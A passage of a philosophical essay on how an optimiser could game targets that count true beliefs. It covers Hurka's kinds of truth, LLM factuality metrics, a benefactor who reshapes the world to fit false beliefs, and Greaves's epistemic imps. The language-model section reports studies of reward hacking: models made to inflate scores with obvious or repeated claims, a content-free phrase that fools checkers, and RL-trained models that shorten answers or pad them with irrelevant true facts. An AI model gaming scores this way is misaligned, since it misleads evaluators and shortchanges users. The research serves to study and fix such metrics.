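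Without the missing formula, an optimiser could not tell how much a belief about a belief adds to the likeness. Someone would first have to decide how much of the world's character lies in what Anna believes about herself. Testing what people can do with their knowledge would not supply the number. As Treanor points out, someone who had learned the encyclopaedia could do far more than someone who had learned the pamphlet, but abilities are no easier to count than truths.

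### Hurka's kinds

Hurka still counts truths but changes how much each additional one is worth. He considers the objection that counting is impossible because anyone who knows one truth also knows endless logical variants of it. He says desire theories have a similar problem, since someone who wants something seems also to want everything logically equivalent to it. His solution is to imagine dividing truths into a large but finite number of kinds, with all the variants of one truth in the same kind. Knowing another truth of the same kind then has either no value or a value that falls rapidly towards zero, so the number of kinds of truth a person knows matters most.

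He does not say how fast the value should fall. Suppose that the first truth of a kind is worth one unit and each further one is worth half as much as the one before. The total for n truths of that kind is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

Ten truths of the same kind are worth about 1.998 units, and any number of them is worth less than two. Anna would therefore gain less from a lifetime of forming beliefs about her own beliefs than from learning one truth in each of two kinds. With 1,000 kinds, nobody's total could reach 2,000 units.

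It matters how quickly the value of each extra truth falls. If the second truth were worth 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, that value would still fall towards zero, but the total would grow without limit. It would pass 10 units at the 12,367th truth and 20 units after about 272 million. That is slow for a person, but an optimiser could keep adding truths.

Talbot objects to a different form of diminishing value, in which every credence loses some value as the total number grows. Adding slightly good credences can then make the whole set worse, because they reduce the value of the very good ones. Hurka's view avoids this, since an extra truth of one kind takes nothing away from truths of other kinds, and under the halving rule it need not take anything from its own kind either. But if each new truth is discounted more than the one before, the order of learning matters. Someone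 who begins with junk would benefit less from learning all human wisdom afterwards, which Talbot thinks is clearly false. Suppose a trivial truth would be worth 0.001 on its own and a deep truth of the same kind 10, and the second one learned counts for half. Learning the trivial one first gives a total of 0.001 + 5, or 5.001, while learning the deep one first gives 10.0005. The repair is to rank the truths in each kind and always give full value to the best, whenever the person learned it.

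A harder problem is deciding what counts as a kind. Hurka says that the division comes from a value judgment, not from nature. The judgment is that knowing a greater variety of truths is better, or perhaps that when the same facts make two propositions true, knowing both is little or no better than knowing one. The test of shared facts works well against padding, because the rain makes both "it is raining" and "it is raining or the moon is cheese" true. It works less well against the other methods. A fact about Anna's mind makes it true that she believes the bridge is green, and a further fact about her mind seems to make the next belief in the series true. Each time she thinks "I am now thinking", a new event makes that thought true.

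The appeal to variety depends on how beliefs are sorted into kinds. If all of Anna's beliefs about her beliefs belong to one kind, a million of them are worth less than two units, but if each level is its own kind, they are worth a million units, the same as under a plain count. Any sensible person can see that the millionth level adds no variety, and Hurka's account relies on such judgements. But an optimiser free to define the kinds itself would divide them finely wherever truths are easy to acquire.

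Fixing the list of kinds in advance would put a ceiling on the total, but the kinds would have to be chosen well. If chemistry is a single kind, the tenth chemical truth a student learns is worth at most 1/512 of what it would be worth alone, and a lifetime of learning chemistry counts for little more than a few scattered facts. Dividing chemistry into a hundred kinds would help, but only someone who knows chemistry can say where the divisions should go.

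Even with a good list, the optimiser would select the easiest truths in each kind. If every truth started at one unit, ten easy pieces of trivia from each of 1,000 kinds would earn about 1,998 of the possible 2,000 units. Hurka, however, weights each truth's starting value by its significance, so the trivia would earn much less, provided that the scale of significance is harder to game than the count.

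## Language models scored on the share of their statements that are true

The cases so far have been imaginary, but there are real, measured ones in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers score these models on how much of their writing is true, and sometimes train them to raise the score.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, proposed a method that many later researchers have adopted or adapted. A language model splits a text into short claims that each contain one piece of information. A checker, either a person or another program, looks for each claim in a chosen source such as Wikipedia. The score is then

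FActScore = (claims that the source supports) / (all claims in the text)

and a model's overall score is the average for all the questions it answers, leaving out those it declines. Human checkers applied this to biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT, as it was in early 2023, scored 58.3%. The score depends on how the text is split, so it inherits the problem of what counts as one truth.

Min and colleagues assumed that every claim matters equally, and they warned that the score doesn't measure how much a text covers. A model can raise its score by saying less or by declining hard questions. A short biography of Mary I of England, in their example, is accurate but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession after her father's annulment. They advised researchers to publish the number of claims and the rate of refusals alongside the score. For example, two small models, Alpaca and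 Vicuna, both scored about 40%, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 46 claims each, roughly 18 of them correct, while Alpaca's contained about 17, roughly 7 of them correct.

Suppose one model writes ten informative claims about a footballer, such as which clubs he played for and when, and scores 70% because seven are true. Another model can score 100% by writing ten uninformative claims, such as that he exists, is a person and plays a sport.

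But FActScore rates texts, while a knowledge target is about what people come to know. Anyone who asks about a footballer already believes that he exists, so the obvious biography would teach a reader almost nothing. The informative one would score higher on a count of the reader's true beliefs, with seven, or a net four if false beliefs are subtracted. Leaving statements out can also raise a share, but not a count of true beliefs. The experiments on these scores measure texts rather than readers' knowledge, so they bear on knowledge targets only by analogy.

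Leaving things out raises the score because models tend to begin with the facts they can state most reliably. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. To see whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put an error into the first sentence and let the model continue, but the rest of the biography was no less accurate than usual. They concluded that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

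### Obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested whether a model could get a high FActScore while saying almost nothing. They wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles. One style stated only obvious things, and the other repeated easy facts in different words and listed the alternatives where the truth was uncertain. They had Mistral, a small model, generate many more texts in each style from these samples. They then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results so that an ordinary request for a biography would produce the chosen style.

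| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with genuine descriptions of people. GPT-2 did badly at repetition, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

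Jiang and colleagues also altered some biographies, changing each correct claim to a false one with a probability of one half. When they added enough obvious or repeated sentences, the altered biographies scored higher than the unaltered ones.

Their remedy, Core, is a filter that selects which claims to check. It never keeps two claims if one of them follows from the other. It also gives each claim c a weight for how surprising it is:

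w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H lists things that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as that the person breathes, exists or is famous. P is a language model's estimate of the probability of the claim given that list. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and a claim with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core drops claims that follow from H, picks the compatible set with the largest total weight, and scores only that set.

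This would remove much of the logical padding that inflates a plain count of truths. "It is raining or the moon is cheese" follows from "it is raining", so Core keeps only one of them, and "it is raining" has at least as much weight because it can't be the more probable of the two. The filter also stops a model from raising its score by listing alternatives. If a text says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, one of the claims must be true, so the text would score 50% without the filter. Core selects the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which is less probable and false, so the text scores 0.

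As the table shows, the ordinary biographies again scored highest with Core. Ordinary answers to medical questions also scored higher than obvious ones. A different scoring method had given the obvious answers 83.6% and the ordinary ones 83.4%, but with Core the obvious answers fell to 4.2% and the ordinary ones to 71.3%.

But a surprising claim may still not be worth knowing. Someone's telephone number is extremely surprising if all we know is that they are a person, so a text copied from a directory would be distinct, informative by Core's measure, and correct. Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra check on whether each claim is relevant. That would exclude telephone numbers from a footballer's biography, but perhaps not the attendance at every match he played. They also say that Core may not stop every way of inflating a score.

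### Phrases with no factual content

The obvious biographies consisted largely of true claims, but some scoring tools also reward phrases that claim nothing. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found this in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* when they tested tools that judge whether a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses".

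On four of the six tools, that fragment alone scored on average over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, the score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

The phrases had little effect when a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the summaries directly, but it tended to rely on what it had learned in training. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents containing deliberate falsehoods, in about 3% of cases it preferred a true summary that the document contradicted to a false one that the document supported. With accurate documents, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

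A perfect checker would give the empty phrases no credit, but it would still mark obvious claims such as "he exists" as correct. Better tools can therefore solve only the first problem.

### Requiring a number of correct claims

A common remedy for short answers is to ask for a certain number of correct claims, K. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted a formula of this kind from an earlier scoring system called SAFE. If a text makes C claims and S of them have support, then

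P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is the share of claims that are correct, and R is how close the text comes to the required number. F1@K is high only if both are high.

If K is 10, a model whose only claim is correct has P = 1 and R = 0.1, so it scores only 0.18 despite a perfect FActScore. The footballer's informative biography, with seven of its ten claims right, has P = R = 0.7 and scores 0.7. The ten obvious claims still score 1, because the formula penalises saying too little but not choosing the easiest truths.

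Splitting sentences into many claims makes a high score easier to get. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number. Song and colleagues wrote new instructions for extracting claims, and human raters preferred the results to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

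It is also unclear what K should be. For each subject, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, so it reflects how much models usually write rather than how much there is to know. If every model wrote less, K would fall. Researchers still use the method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K to the median number of supported claims and uses GPT-5 to check them.

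### Training models to score well

In the experiments with Core, the researchers set out to inflate the score, but similar behaviour can appear when researchers are trying to make a model more accurate. They usually try to improve accuracy through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer a reward of 1 if all its claims were correct and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and for thin answers. After training, the share of correct claims in biographies by one of their models, Qwen3-4B, rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2. On LongFact, a set of questions about many subjects, the share rose from 89.9% to 96.2% and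 the number fell from 22.6 to 11.2.

Multiplying the two figures gives the number of correct claims. On LongFact it fell from about 20 per answer to 11, so the model's answers became more accurate but contained roughly half as many correct claims. In a version of the training that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, correct claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 per biography but still fell on LongFact, to about 14 per answer.

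Wang and colleagues tried two ways to make the answers fuller. In one, a language model compared each answer with the untrained model's and rewarded the more informative one. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judging model kept choosing the short ones. In the other, they rewarded the number of claims directly. The answers got longer, but they were the least accurate of all on the three sets of long questions.

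Researchers at Meta paid only for extra claims that were correct. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward made of up to three parts. For an answer with T claims, F of them correct, the reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second the number of correct claims, and the third relevance and general quality. λ and μ weight the second and third parts. The table gives averages for six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answers above the original model's.

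| Reward | Claims that are correct | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and number (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training for accuracy alone did not reduce the number of correct claims here, but it made the answers less useful. When training also rewarded the number of correct claims, the model gave 63% more of them than the original, with far fewer errors, but the judge liked its answers least. Chen and colleagues found that it had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were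 not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

This is the closest measured counterpart to the town that memorises the digits of pi. It is also a small test of diminishing value, because the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the last, although the total can still grow without limit. Unlike in Hurka's proposal, the discount applied to all claims together, so a tenth claim earned the same whether it was about Wildes or immigration law.

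Rewarding relevance fixed most of the problem. Without a reward for the number of claims, the answers were more accurate than the original model's, contained more correct claims and won more comparisons. When Chen and colleagues put more weight on the number of claims, the irrelevant facts returned. The relevance figures depend on the reliability of the model used as a judge, since no people rated the answers. However, the judge in the final test was a different model from the one used in training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines factual rewards with a reward for general quality, and penalizes answers that are too long or redundant.

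### Weighting claims by importance

A count of true claims doesn't measure whether they answer the question. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and removed or falsified the most important fact in each. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answers either left out that he was Apache or called him Sioux, and kept everything else about his life. FActScore was about the same when the key fact was missing, and only 5 to 7% lower when it was wrong.

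A typical response to a question with one correct answer contained about 22 claims, and a language model classed only about four of them as vital. Wanner and colleagues proposed scoring the vital claims separately, which detected errors more reliably.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, start from what an answer ought to contain. Their system finds documents about the question and extracts a list of facts from them, with instructions to avoid general statements that would apply to many things. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, with adjustable weights, into the fact's importance. The score for an answer is

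importance-weighted recall = (total importance of the facts it covers) / (total importance of all the facts on the list)

Suppose the list for Geronimo has five facts. His tribe gets 5 on both scales, and the other four facts get 3 on both. If the two ratings count equally and are added, his tribe has an importance of 2 and the others have 1 each. An answer that omits only the tribe covers four of the five facts, or 80%, but its weighted recall is 4/6, or 67%. An answer with ten obvious claims would score close to 0, because the list should contain nothing like them.

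Measuring recall alone would reward a model for making as many claims as possible, so Jafari and colleagues also measure precision, the share of claims that the documents support. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, none among the strongest today. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list. It had the highest recall, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. On biographies it scored highest on both, with only 10.9% recall and 14.1% precision. These figures count all facts equally. When the researchers ranked the facts by importance, the models covered a larger share of the few most important ones than of the whole list.

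They concluded that models are generally better at precision than at recall. Their results support this for biographies and for a third set of questions, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The low precision figures may also reflect gaps in the documents as much as errors by the models, since a true claim counts as unsupported if the documents do not mention it.

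Importance-weighted recall handles the footballer's obvious biography better than the other scores do, but it relies on a language model to rate what matters and on someone to ask a question. If a person asks how many grains of sand are on the beach at Coney Island, the number deserves a 5 on both scales. That is reasonable for a chatbot, whose users decide what they want to know. An optimiser with a general target for human knowledge might also get to choose the questions, and it would score best by choosing ones with easy answers.

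## A benefactor who changes the world to fit what people believe

An optimiser that runs out of questions with easy answers can sometimes change the answers. Suppose a town's new library opened last month on Station Road. The town guide, which is usually accurate, misprinted the address, and 1,000 residents who have not yet been there believe the library is on Mill Street. A benefactor wants them to have true beliefs about it. Explaining the mistake in person would take ten minutes per resident, or about 167 hours in all. But the library is a small prefabricated building, and a crew could move it to Mill Street by lorry in 100 hours of work. Like painting the grey bridge green, this would make all 1,000 beliefs true without changing anyone's mind. None of the philosophers discussed below considers this case, so the verdicts on it are inferences from their accounts.

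### Which beliefs a change in the world can make true

World-shaping, meaning changing the facts and leaving the beliefs as they are, is most efficient for errors that many people share. The time needed for teaching grows with the number of people who are wrong, while moving the library always takes 100 hours. Moving it is faster once more than 600 people share the mistake. If 10,000 people shared it, teaching them would take about 1,667 hours. If each of the 1,000 residents had a different mistake, about an aunt's address or a dentist's name, the benefactor would need to make 1,000 separate changes.

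Changing the world to fit people's beliefs works less well when people disagree. Suppose 1,000 residents think the library is on Mill Street, 400 think it is on Church Lane, and 300 have been there and know it is on Station Road. Moving it to Mill Street raises the number who are right from 300 to 1,000, but makes those 300 wrong. No other location would do better, because more people think it is on Mill Street than anywhere else. Teaching people where the library is could make all 1,700 right. One person's beliefs can also conflict. Someone who thinks the library is on Mill Street and also next to the station, which is somewhere else, will be wrong about something wherever the library goes.

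Moving the building also makes some true beliefs false. The 1,000 residents presumably took it for granted that the library was still where it had opened, which was true until the move. If unspoken assumptions count as beliefs, each resident has gained one true belief and lost another.

Nobody can change the past, mathematics or the laws of nature to fit what people believe. Residents who believe that the library opened on Mill Street, a child who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54, and an adult who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum will all stay wrong until someone teaches them otherwise. Changing what words mean doesn't correct these beliefs either. If the benefactor swapped the street signs, residents would give the right answer to a questionnaire that asked which street the library was on. But anyone who thinks of Mill Street as the road by the river would still walk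 to the river and find no library.

Much of what schools teach is therefore safe from this kind of gaming. The beliefs at risk are about particular present or future things that someone can change, such as where buildings are, what shops sell and who holds which job.

### Whether the residents know where the library is

Moving the library makes the residents' beliefs about its location true. Those beliefs are also justified, since the residents relied on a guide that is usually accurate. Whether the residents know where the library is depends on what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief.

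A common suggestion is that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. This would not exclude the library if the benefactor were determined enough. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, described a man called Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever Temp looks, someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are bound to be true, so luck is not the problem, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard thought that Temp's beliefs had "the wrong direction of fit with the facts", and that no condition like safety could rule them out on that basis. It makes no difference if Temp also has good reasons to trust the thermometer.

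Pritchard concluded that a known belief must also be true because of the person's own cognitive ability. Ernest Sosa holds a similar view, which Piller's *Knowledge as Achievement* explains with Sosa's example of an archer. A known belief is true because of the believer's skill, just as a good shot hits the target because of the archer's skill. Temp does not meet this condition, because the hidden helper makes his beliefs true.

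The library is a harder case for conditions of this kind. The residents used some skill in consulting a usually reliable source. That skill led to their belief, and the benefactor moved the library because of what they believed, so their skill is part of the reason the belief is true. A defender could answer that the benefactor's decision is a much bigger part. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argued that Pritchard's theory does not guarantee the right direction of fit even with its ability condition, and the library may be an example.

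Hurka thinks that a condition of this kind suits achievement but runs in the wrong direction for knowledge. To achieve a goal, a person must pursue it competently, by choosing a means with close to the best available chance of success, and that competence must help explain the success. The chance can be fairly low, as when one of three equal favourites wins an Olympic sprint. The explanation in achievement runs from the mind to the world, whereas in knowledge it should run from the fact that makes a belief true to the person's justification for it. When someone sees a sheep in a field, for instance, the sheep causes the visual experience that justifies believing a sheep is there.

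Two of Hurka's cases show how this works. In both, someone reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and the room is at 20 degrees. In the first, the reading is accurate, but a demon who wants the person to believe that it is 20 degrees would have altered the reading if the temperature had been different. The person knows the temperature, because it caused the reading and the demon did not have to intervene. In the second, the thermometer is random and an angel changes the temperature to match it. The person does not know the temperature, because the reading explains the temperature and not the other way round. The residents likewise do not know where the library is, because it is on Mill Street as a result of the entry in the guide, and its location does not explain the entry.

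However, Hurka also allows the fact and the evidence to have a common cause. Someone who sees a farmer leading a sheep towards a field can know that the sheep will be there later, because the farmer's action causes both what the person sees and where the sheep ends up. The misprint seems to be a common cause too, since it gave the residents their evidence and led the benefactor to put the library on Mill Street.

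A further condition excludes the case by requiring the person to make a roughly accurate and justified assumption about how the fact and the evidence are connected. The residents fail it because they wrongly assume that whoever compiled the guide had recorded the library's actual address. Hurka needs this condition for cases such as thieves stealing the farmer's sheep, getting lost, and leaving it in the field he was heading for. Without it, almost any justified true belief might count as knowledge, since all facts may have a common cause in the Big Bang.

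The benefactor would still score well on a target based on Hurka's values. Hurka values truth and justification separately, and thinks that the right connection between them adds value. He illustrates the general idea by supposing that two things worth 5 units each are worth 15 together when they are connected, but he does not say how much the connection adds in the case of knowledge. If we use his numbers, each resident's justified false belief is worth 5 units, moving the library raises this to 10, and teaching would raise it to 15. Teaching is then slightly better, because it gains 60 units per hour of work and moving the library gains 50. But if 10,000 people shared the mistake, moving the library would gain 500 units per hour, while teaching would still gain 60.

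The benefactor set out to put the library on Mill Street, chose a sensible means and succeeded because of it, so this may also count as an achievement. But it is one person's achievement, and the aim was to give 1,000 people knowledge.

### After people have looked

The residents' beliefs fall short of knowledge only until they walk down Mill Street and see the library. The building then causes their evidence, just as the sheep did. Their beliefs are now true, justified and safe, thanks to their own eyesight, and they are right about how their evidence is connected to the facts. On every account above, they know where the library is. The benefactor would get full credit even under a target that counted only knowledge in Hurka's sense.

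But a visit would also have given people knowledge if the library had stayed on Station Road. Those who went to Mill Street would have found no library, asked someone, and learned the correct address. The benefit of moving the library is that it saves them a wasted walk. Errors that last for years tend to be about things that people never check, and in those cases changing the world to fit their beliefs leaves them with true beliefs that are not knowledge.

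Nothing seems wrong with the belief of a resident who has seen the library on Mill Street, but the resident may now trust the guide more than it deserves. Suppose the guide contains twenty other misprints, which too few people have noticed for the benefactor to bother with. Anyone who tests the guide by looking for the library will find it at the printed address and become more confident in the other addresses.

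The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s article on the value of knowledge begins with Plato's related worry that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there as well as knowledge would. In its account, Plato answered that knowledge is tied down to the truth, so a traveller who has it is less likely to lose confidence when the road seems to go the wrong way. The residents' beliefs, before they visit, are tied to the benefactor instead. If the benefactor corrected every misprint by changing the town, the guide would never be wrong and people would have little reason to check it. Their beliefs would stay true only as long as the benefactor kept working, and they would have had no practice at noticing mistakes. For Kauppinen, who thinks that how people inquire matters more than what they inquire into, this would be a loss even if no belief ever turned out to be false.

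Someone who wants beliefs to stay true also has a reason to prevent change. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents knows where 50 others live, and a tenth of the town moves house every year. About 5,000 of these beliefs would then go out of date each year if nobody updated them. Forbidding people to move would keep them all true. These beliefs meet Hurka's conditions without trickery, since people learned the addresses by visiting one another, so no stricter definition of knowledge would rule out a town frozen in this way. Such a town is bad because its people cannot live where they want and have lost the chance to achieve anything that involves changing it. Making the world simpler is a related method, which matters more for theories that value understanding.

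The same is true of grim beliefs. Suppose a false rumour persuades 1,000 people that a healthy neighbour is dying. Poisoning her would make their beliefs true, and after visiting her they would know that she was dying. In *Event Summary*, Moore (2024) reports that Hurka does not think it better to know about good things than bad ones, if both explain equally much. On that view, knowing that she is dying is worth as much as knowing that she is well. Hurka can easily condemn the poisoning, because he values many things besides knowledge. But under a target that measures only knowledge, nothing that makes the poisoning wrong would count against it, and it would be the better option whenever it was easier than persuading 1,000 people that she was healthy.

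Piller thinks that some things are better not known, such as that no one loves you. Suppose someone wrongly believes this. Friends could correct the mistake by showing their affection, or a benefactor could make the belief true by turning them all against the person. Either method would produce one true belief. Piller also denies that achievements are always good, and imagines an archer who skilfully hits a child on a playground, an excellent shot with nothing good in it. A defender of achievement can say that the skill has some value but the harm vastly outweighs it. A defender of knowledge could say the same about the friendless person's knowledge, but this reply requires weighing knowledge against something else.

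### Keeping a promise

People often make one another's beliefs true by changing the world to fit them, and there is usually nothing wrong with this. Suppose Leila tells a friend on Wednesday that she will return a library book on Friday, and the friend believes her. On Friday Leila returns the book, partly because her friend is counting on it.

Hurka's account can explain why the friend may know as early as Wednesday that Leila will return the book. Leila's intention causes both her promise, which is the friend's evidence, and her trip on Friday, so the case resembles the farmer leading the sheep. The friend also understands that the book will go back because Leila intends to return it, whereas the residents wrongly thought that the guide had recorded where the library already was. Similarly, a bus driver leaves at 9.15 because that is the time in the timetable, and passengers who understand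 this can know when the bus will leave.

If the benefactor had announced the plan to move the library, the residents would have been in the friend's position. But the benefactor would have had to reach all 1,000 of them, and could have told them the correct address instead. Moving the library saves effort only because nobody has to tell the residents anything.

An optimiser could also produce knowledge with little effort by making promises and keeping them. It could promise 1,000 people that a certain lamp will come on at noon, and then switch it on. If they had good reason to trust the promise, they would all know something new. Nobody would have deceived them, and the only flaw in this knowledge would be that it is trivial.

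### Whether false belief is bad for a person

The incentive to change the world is stronger if false beliefs count against the score. Suppose a true belief adds 1 to the score and a false one subtracts f. Correcting a false belief, or changing the world to make it true, then raises the score by 1 + f, while teaching someone a truth on a subject where they had no belief raises it by only 1.

Suppose a lesson of the second kind takes four minutes, because there is no mistake to argue against. In the 100 hours it takes to move the library, the benefactor could instead teach 1,500 new truths, a gain of 1,500 units. Moving the library gains 1,000 units if f is 0 and 2,000 if f is 1, so it is the better use of the time only in the second case.

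Rice thinks that false beliefs do no direct harm, so he would set f at 0. He reached that view partly by comparing cases with and without false beliefs, and partly by considering the role false beliefs play in the pursuit of good things.

Shelly Kagan is less sure that they are harmless. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, he asks what lowers well-being in the way that knowledge raises it, if knowledge is good for people. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, explains that Kagan wants theories of well-being to identify robust bads, which make a life worse in their own right. Pain is a robust bad, while the absence of pleasure is only worse than pleasure. Ignorance is one candidate for the opposite of knowledge, but Heathwood points out that even the most knowledgeable person is ignorant of infinitely many truths, so if ignorance were a robust bad, everyone's life might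 be infinitely bad. Other candidates are false belief, unjustified belief, and belief that is both.

Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, reports that Kagan thinks the worst state is a false belief that goes against the evidence, and that this state is bad for a person. The 1,000 residents are not in it, because their evidence pointed to Mill Street, but someone who had seen the library on Station Road and still insisted that it was on Mill Street would be. A target that gave such beliefs a large negative value would reward the benefactor most for moving the library to match the beliefs of people who had ignored the evidence.

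Kagan does not draw that conclusion, and it follows only if the state is so bad because the beliefs are false. Mathison thinks it is so bad because people have misused reason. If so, moving the library would not help much, because people who ignored good evidence that it was on Station Road would be no more reasonable once it was on Mill Street.

Mathison also describes Hurka's earlier view that how bad a false belief is depends on what it is about. False beliefs about one's own surroundings and place in the world, such as those of someone in Nozick's experience machine, are a greater evil than the corresponding true beliefs are a good. By contrast, knowing the laws of nature is a significant good, but Aristotle's mistakes about physics were little or no evil, partly because his beliefs may have been justified. Hurka was discussing what makes the world better, not specifically what is good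 for the person, but Mathison thinks the point plausibly applies to well-being too.

If Hurka is right, the incentive is strongest for the beliefs that a benefactor can most easily make true. A benefactor cannot make mistaken physics true, but many false beliefs about a person's own life concern things that someone could change. If a true belief of this kind is worth 1 unit and a false one is worth −3, making a false one true gains 4 units, as much as teaching four new truths. The benefactor might persuade the deceived spouse's partner to become faithful. Most people would welcome that, for reasons that have little to do with the number of true beliefs, but the spouse would still be wrong about the years before the change.

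## Greaves's imps: one false belief that makes many others accurate

A benefactor who moves a library changes the fact that a false belief is about, without changing the belief. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves described a stranger case, in which holding one false belief makes many of a person's other beliefs accurate.

Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing on the grass in front of her, in plain view. In a summerhouse nearby are n more children, each of whom may come out to play in a minute. These children can read Emily's mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, they will all come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of them will roll a die and come out only on an even number. In general, if her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the others comes out with a chance of 1 − x/2.

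Suppose Emily wants accurate credences about all the children, and measures them by adding up the Brier score for each child, so that a lower total is better. If she believes her eyes, she is exactly right about the child on the grass. The best she can do about each of the others is a credence of 0.5, which will be half a unit from the truth whatever that child does. If she denies that the child is there, she is completely wrong about that child but can be certain, correctly, that all the others will come out. The totals are

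honest belief: 0 + n × 0.5² = n/4

false belief: 1 + n × 0 = 1

The false belief scores better than the honest one when n is more than 4. With ten children in the summerhouse, the false belief scores 1 and the honest belief scores 2.5. Partial denial also helps. If Emily lowers her credence in the child on the grass to 0.5, and so raises her credence in each of the others to 0.75, she lowers her expected score to 2.125. On other measures of accuracy, the false belief may not score better with ten children, but Konek and Levinstein point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that for any measure, one can construct a version of the case in which it does.

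Greaves called this offer an epistemic bribe. She acknowledged that intuitions about it conflict, but in the ordinary sense of rationality, it is irrational for Emily to deny that a child is standing in front of her. This is a problem for any view that judges a person's beliefs by their total accuracy, because gains on ten propositions can make up for a loss on one. Emily can produce those gains herself, since her beliefs change the facts.

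### Versions of epistemic decision theory

Epistemic decision theory applies the theory of rational choice to belief. It treats each set of credences a person could have as an option, and accuracy as the thing to maximise. An option's expected score is the average of its accuracy scores across the possible situations, weighted by how probable each situation is. The versions Greaves compared differ in which probabilities they use.

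The simplest version, modelled on the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, uses the person's current probabilities. If Emily starts out honest, she thinks each summerhouse child has an even chance of coming out. By those probabilities, her present credences have an expected score of 2.5 and the credences she would have after taking the bribe have one of 6, so she should stay honest. But this calculation leaves out the bribe's effect, which is to bring the children out. Savage meant his theory only for choices that do not affect how probable the situations are. Greaves also objected that its advice can depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

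On the evidential version, Emily should use the probability of each situation given that she adopts the credences in question. On the causal version, she should use the probability each situation would have if she adopted them. These probabilities differ when a belief is a sign of something it does not cause, as optimism would be of good health if one gene produced both. Emily's denial is both a sign that the children will come out and a cause of it, so both versions give the scores of 1 and 2.5 and favour the bribe.

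In a refinement of the causal version, a person keeps revising a tentative choice until it is stable. Greaves found that this gives sensible answers in most of her puzzles. In one, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her the less confident she is of promotion, so a credence of x gives her a chance of 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, and that credence also has the best expected score. Revision does not help Emily, because adopting the denial has the best expected score whatever she tentatively believes. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, say that only the imps, among Greaves's five cases, are a problem for every form of the theory she discusses.

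### Whether the list of propositions is cherry-picked

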